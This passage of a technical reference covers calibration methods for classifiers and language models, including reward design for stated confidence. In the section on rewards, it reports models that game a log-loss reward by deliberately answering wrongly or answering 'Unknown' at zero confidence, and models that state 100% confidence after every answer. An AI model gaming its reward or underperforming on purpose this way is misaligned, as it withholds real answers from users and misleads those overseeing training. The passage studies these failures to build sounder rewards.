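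| Data set | Network | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% |
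| Reuters (articles by topic) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling replaces the single divisor with a full linear map of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it raised the 110-layer ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling's single parameter can also be insufficient with two classes. If a model assigns every answer an 80% probability of being correct but only 40% are correct, the best temperature is infinite and lowers the probability only to 50%. Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b, and the added constant allows it to reach 40%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence that language models convey through words like "probably", and Platt scaling consistently beat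 temperature scaling and two binning methods.

Kalampalikis and colleagues try to avoid the separate calibration step and its held-out data. They train the whole network on log loss but give the final layer a lower learning rate, so that it adjusts slowly to the rest. On three image data sets, this and similar variants mostly matched or beat the corresponding corrections fitted afterwards, though most differences were within the variation between runs. The exception was matrix scaling on CIFAR-10, which did better when fitted afterwards on held-out data.

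### Outcomes that are uncertain in themselves

A photograph in CIFAR-10 nearly always has one right label, so an ideal classifier would be almost certain about every image. This reference is more concerned with outcomes like rain or survival, about which even an ideal classifier would often be uncertain. Liu and colleagues built a test of this kind with known true probabilities. They took photographs of faces with known ages, assigned each person a risk of a made-up disease based on age, and drew a 0 or 1 for each person with that probability. The network was given only the photographs and the outcomes.

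When the network was trained to the end on log loss, it memorised the outcomes and its probabilities collapsed to 0 or 1. The same network trained with the same loss was well calibrated when Liu and colleagues drew fresh outcomes from the true risks before every pass through the data. The miscalibration therefore came from training repeatedly on a single outcome per face, not from the loss.

The usual remedy is early stopping. The table gives the root mean squared error between the predicted and true risk on test photographs, for three of the five ways Liu and colleagues tied risk to age.

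| Method | Risk equal to age/100 | Risk rising steeply around age 29 | Risk rising slowly from 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, stopped early | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.069 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.248 | 0.069 |
| The same, with Platt scaling | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.064 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.066 |
| CaPE | 0.132 | 0.227 | 0.063 |

Liu and colleagues' own method, CaPE, starts from the early-stopped network and alternates between training it on the recorded outcomes and on the frequency of 1s among cases with similar predictions. It stopped the network from memorising and did best in most settings.

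Stopping early left a typical error of 0.2 in the first column, which is large for a risk that a doctor might act on. Using fresh outcomes at every pass reduced it to 0.107. Some of the remaining error presumably comes from guessing ages from faces. In the second column, the error was still 0.231 with fresh outcomes, and a mistake of a few years around age 29 changes the risk a great deal in that column.

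They found the same pattern on three real tasks, where the true probabilities are unknown. One network used half an hour of rain radar to predict whether rainfall would increase or decrease an hour later. Its calibration error was 10.9% after early stopping, 7.0% after Platt scaling and 5.1% with CaPE. For predictions of five-year survival from microscope slides of lung tumours, the corresponding errors were 12.3%, 10.3% and 9.5%. The survival forecasts were weak under every method, with squared errors of 0.23 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

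### What binning does to the calibration error

Most of these figures are expected calibration errors, which average the gaps between forecast and observed frequency over bins. This average can overestimate or underestimate the true calibration error.

Chance alone produces a gap in a bin with few cases, and gaps in different bins do not cancel because the measure uses absolute values. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a measured error of about 0.038 on 1,000 cases and 0.004 on 100,000. On the film-review test set above, which has 1,821 sentences, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 would show an error of about 2%, so the 1.84% left after temperature scaling may be entirely noise.

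Wide bins can instead underestimate calibration error, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.61, for events that happen 51% of the time, and half are 0.65, for events that happen 75% of the time. With 15 equal-width bins, both values fall in the bin from 0.600 to 0.667. The average forecast and the average frequency in that bin are both 0.63, so the measured error is zero, although every forecast is off by 0.10.

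More bins reduce the cancelling of errors within each bin but increase the noise. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound for forecasts whose true frequency changes smoothly. Under this bound, the number of bins should grow as the cube root of the number of cases, so a hundred times more data calls for nearly five times as many bins. Few studies adjust the number of bins this way. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and Liu and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of cases, so a calibration error of 5% in one study is not the same quantity as 5% in the other.

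Calibration error, even when computed exactly, does not measure how well a model separates the cases. Liu and colleagues knew the true risks for the faces, so they could test how closely each measure tracked the error against those risks. Across the methods in the first column of the table and a few others, the squared error against the 0/1 outcomes had a correlation of 0.996 with the error against the true risks. For the expected calibration error and two related measures, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71. A developer who needs one number for choosing between models should therefore use a strictly proper loss on fresh cases, and use the calibration error to see what kind of mistake the model makes.

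### Language models before reinforcement learning

Developers pretrain a language model by minimising the log loss of its next-token predictions across a huge body of text, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that answer. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it no longer was after reinforcement learning.

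Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why pretraining on log loss should have this effect. Pick out the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let b be the model's total probability for the set and a the share of real text that falls in it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the set by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The expected log loss changes by

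−a log s + log(sb + 1 − b),

and at s = 1 the slope of this is b − a. If the two shares differ, a small change of s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. With b = 0.3 and a = 0.2, for instance, the best s saves 0.026 nats. This is a cousin of the post-processing gap in the previous section. It rests on the same kind of assumption, that the model can learn the rescaling and that training has found at least a local minimum.

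The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this property a weak form of calibration. The property concerns one threshold, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives every text the same probability has it too. It also concerns which text comes next, which is not always the same as which answer is true. If 70% of the people who write about a topic repeat a popular mistake, a calibrated next-token predictor gives the mistake a probability of 70%. On exam questions, the likely next text and the true answer mostly coincide, because the right letter usually follows the question in the training text.

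Calibration in this sense does not prevent falsehoods, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the 2023 forerunner of this work, argued that it makes some of them unavoidable. If a pretrained model has to give a birthday for someone whose birthday was not in its training text, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Those probabilities are right, but the date it produces is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

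From this they conclude that a model that never makes things up must be badly calibrated, in the narrow sense that its output doesn't match the training text. A model that says "I don't know" where the training text would have a date is badly calibrated in this sense, but it can still be perfectly calibrated about the answers it does give. When Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, they counted wrong answers and refusals to answer, and did not measure calibration.

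Calibration is harder to measure when a vendor shows only the model's answer, not its probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, Plaud and colleagues use a setting in some interfaces that adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. If they add −1.39 to the logit for "yes", the model answers "yes" only if its original probability of "yes" was at least 0.8. Log loss and squared error are both weighted averages of decision losses over all thresholds, so one query per question, at a random threshold, gives an unbiased estimate of either. The log loss estimate can be very noisy if the model makes many confident mistakes.

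### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the probability that the model gives to correct answers. This is highest when the model gives all its probability to its best guess. The employer described earlier in this reference makes the same mistake by paying the expert the probability given to what happened. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that training with this reward will make a model overconfident.

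For a model that chooses among listed options, subtracting the chosen option's probability from the reward fixes this problem. The reward becomes c − p, where c is 1 if the sampled option was right and 0 if not, and p is the probability the model gave that option. The average training update is the sum over options of each option's average reward times the gradient of its probability, which equals half the negative gradient of the squared error. If one of two options is right 70% of the time and the model gives it 0.7, the average rewards are 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for that option and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the other, so on average the probabilities don't change. *SanSi*, whose lower calibration error was mentioned earlier, trains on a reward of this kind. *Narrow Decision Models* adds that when the right label is known, a developer can minimise the squared error directly and avoid the noise of sampling.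 Reinforcement learning is needed when only the outcome of the chosen option is visible.

A chat model usually writes its confidence as a number beside its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining two passages, and removed none, one or both of those passages from the text it received. Their method, RLCR, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward is therefore higher for answers that are more likely to be right, and for any given answer it is highest when the model states p.

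| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other data sets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same answers, confidence from a second model trained with log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| The same answers, second model trained with squared error | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
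| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pretraining calibrates next-token probabilities, but writing "90%" after an answer is a different skill, and the pretrained model did badly at it. The model rewarded only for correct answers was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37%. Its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These results are consistent with the model writing "100%" after every answer.

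The third row is the design this reference mostly covers, a separate classifier trained with log loss on whether the answer was right. It came close to RLCR on familiar questions. It did somewhat better than the same classifier trained with squared error, and clearly better on unfamiliar data. Unlike RLCR, it needs a second large model at every use.

When the same model chooses the answer and states its confidence, training with log loss can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the reward is the negative log loss alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.673 when it honestly states 60% confidence. It gets 0 if it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the honest response to 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is still below 0. With this bonus, a deliberately wrong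 answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Passage questions, easy | Passage questions, hard | DeepMath, easy |
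|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss × 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness and squared error × 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

Some of the models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the doubled squared error, a model gets a higher reward by giving up when its chance of success is below one half, so accuracy fell most on the hard questions. Tan and colleagues state that a reward must be proper and must also give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at any stated confidence. Log loss at full weight violates the second condition for confidences below 0.27. Scaled down to 0.19, it violates the condition only below about 0.005, so it is usable as a reward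 if the developer clips confidences to exclude those values.

Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while RLCR's reward produced well-calibrated ones on most of the data sets. The evidence so far comes from small open models of two to seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward a confidence that the model has actually written. If the model writes 95% beside every answer, training cannot reinforce 60% on the questions where that would be accurate.

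### Changed data

Temperature scaling and related methods assume that future cases will resemble the held-out cases. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested that assumption in December 2026 on Jev 1.13 and Laya, two models of a new kind that take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. Jev 1.13 is available only through its vendor's online interface, while Laya's weights are public. The developers of both made calibration a training goal. Laya's reward combines three strictly proper scoring rules, including log loss.

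Software often acts on such a model's prediction when the confidence exceeds a threshold and asks a person otherwise. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the cases handled without a person. A threshold that just reached the target on the calibration sample broke the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases came from the same source, because the threshold that looks best on a sample usually owes part of its result to chance. Learn then Test, a method that requires a statistical margin, kept the guarantee in all 190.

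A margin allows for sampling error but not for a change in the data. Brom and Weigang calibrated a 95% threshold for Jev on English requests, and it held in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Guarantees calibrated on clean text also failed on text with ordinary typing errors. Training Laya on text with typing errors raised its accuracy on such text and did not reduce its accuracy on clean text. Other groups' results for Jev also vary with the test. It was well calibrated across 37 data sets in one evaluation and systematically underconfident on a synthetic benchmark in another.

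A single temperature also cannot be right everywhere. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that networks tend to be overconfident far from their training data, so a temperature fitted to the average can leave them underconfident near that data. Their method works on ensembles and fits two numbers by minimizing log loss on held-out data. One divides all the logits, like a temperature, and the other scales the differences between the ensemble's members.

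Suppose two networks both give a familiar case a logit of 2, but give an unfamiliar case logits of 5 and −1. Their average probability is 0.88 for the familiar case and 0.63 for the unfamiliar one. Doubling each logit's difference from the mean logit doesn't change the familiar case, where the networks agree, but it changes the unfamiliar case's logits to 8 and −4, which lowers the average probability to 0.51. On text-classification tasks, this correction cut the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods, and a corrected ensemble of five networks could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. Scaling the differences can only widen disagreement that already exists, so if all the networks give an unfamiliar case the same confident logit, they remain as overconfident as before.
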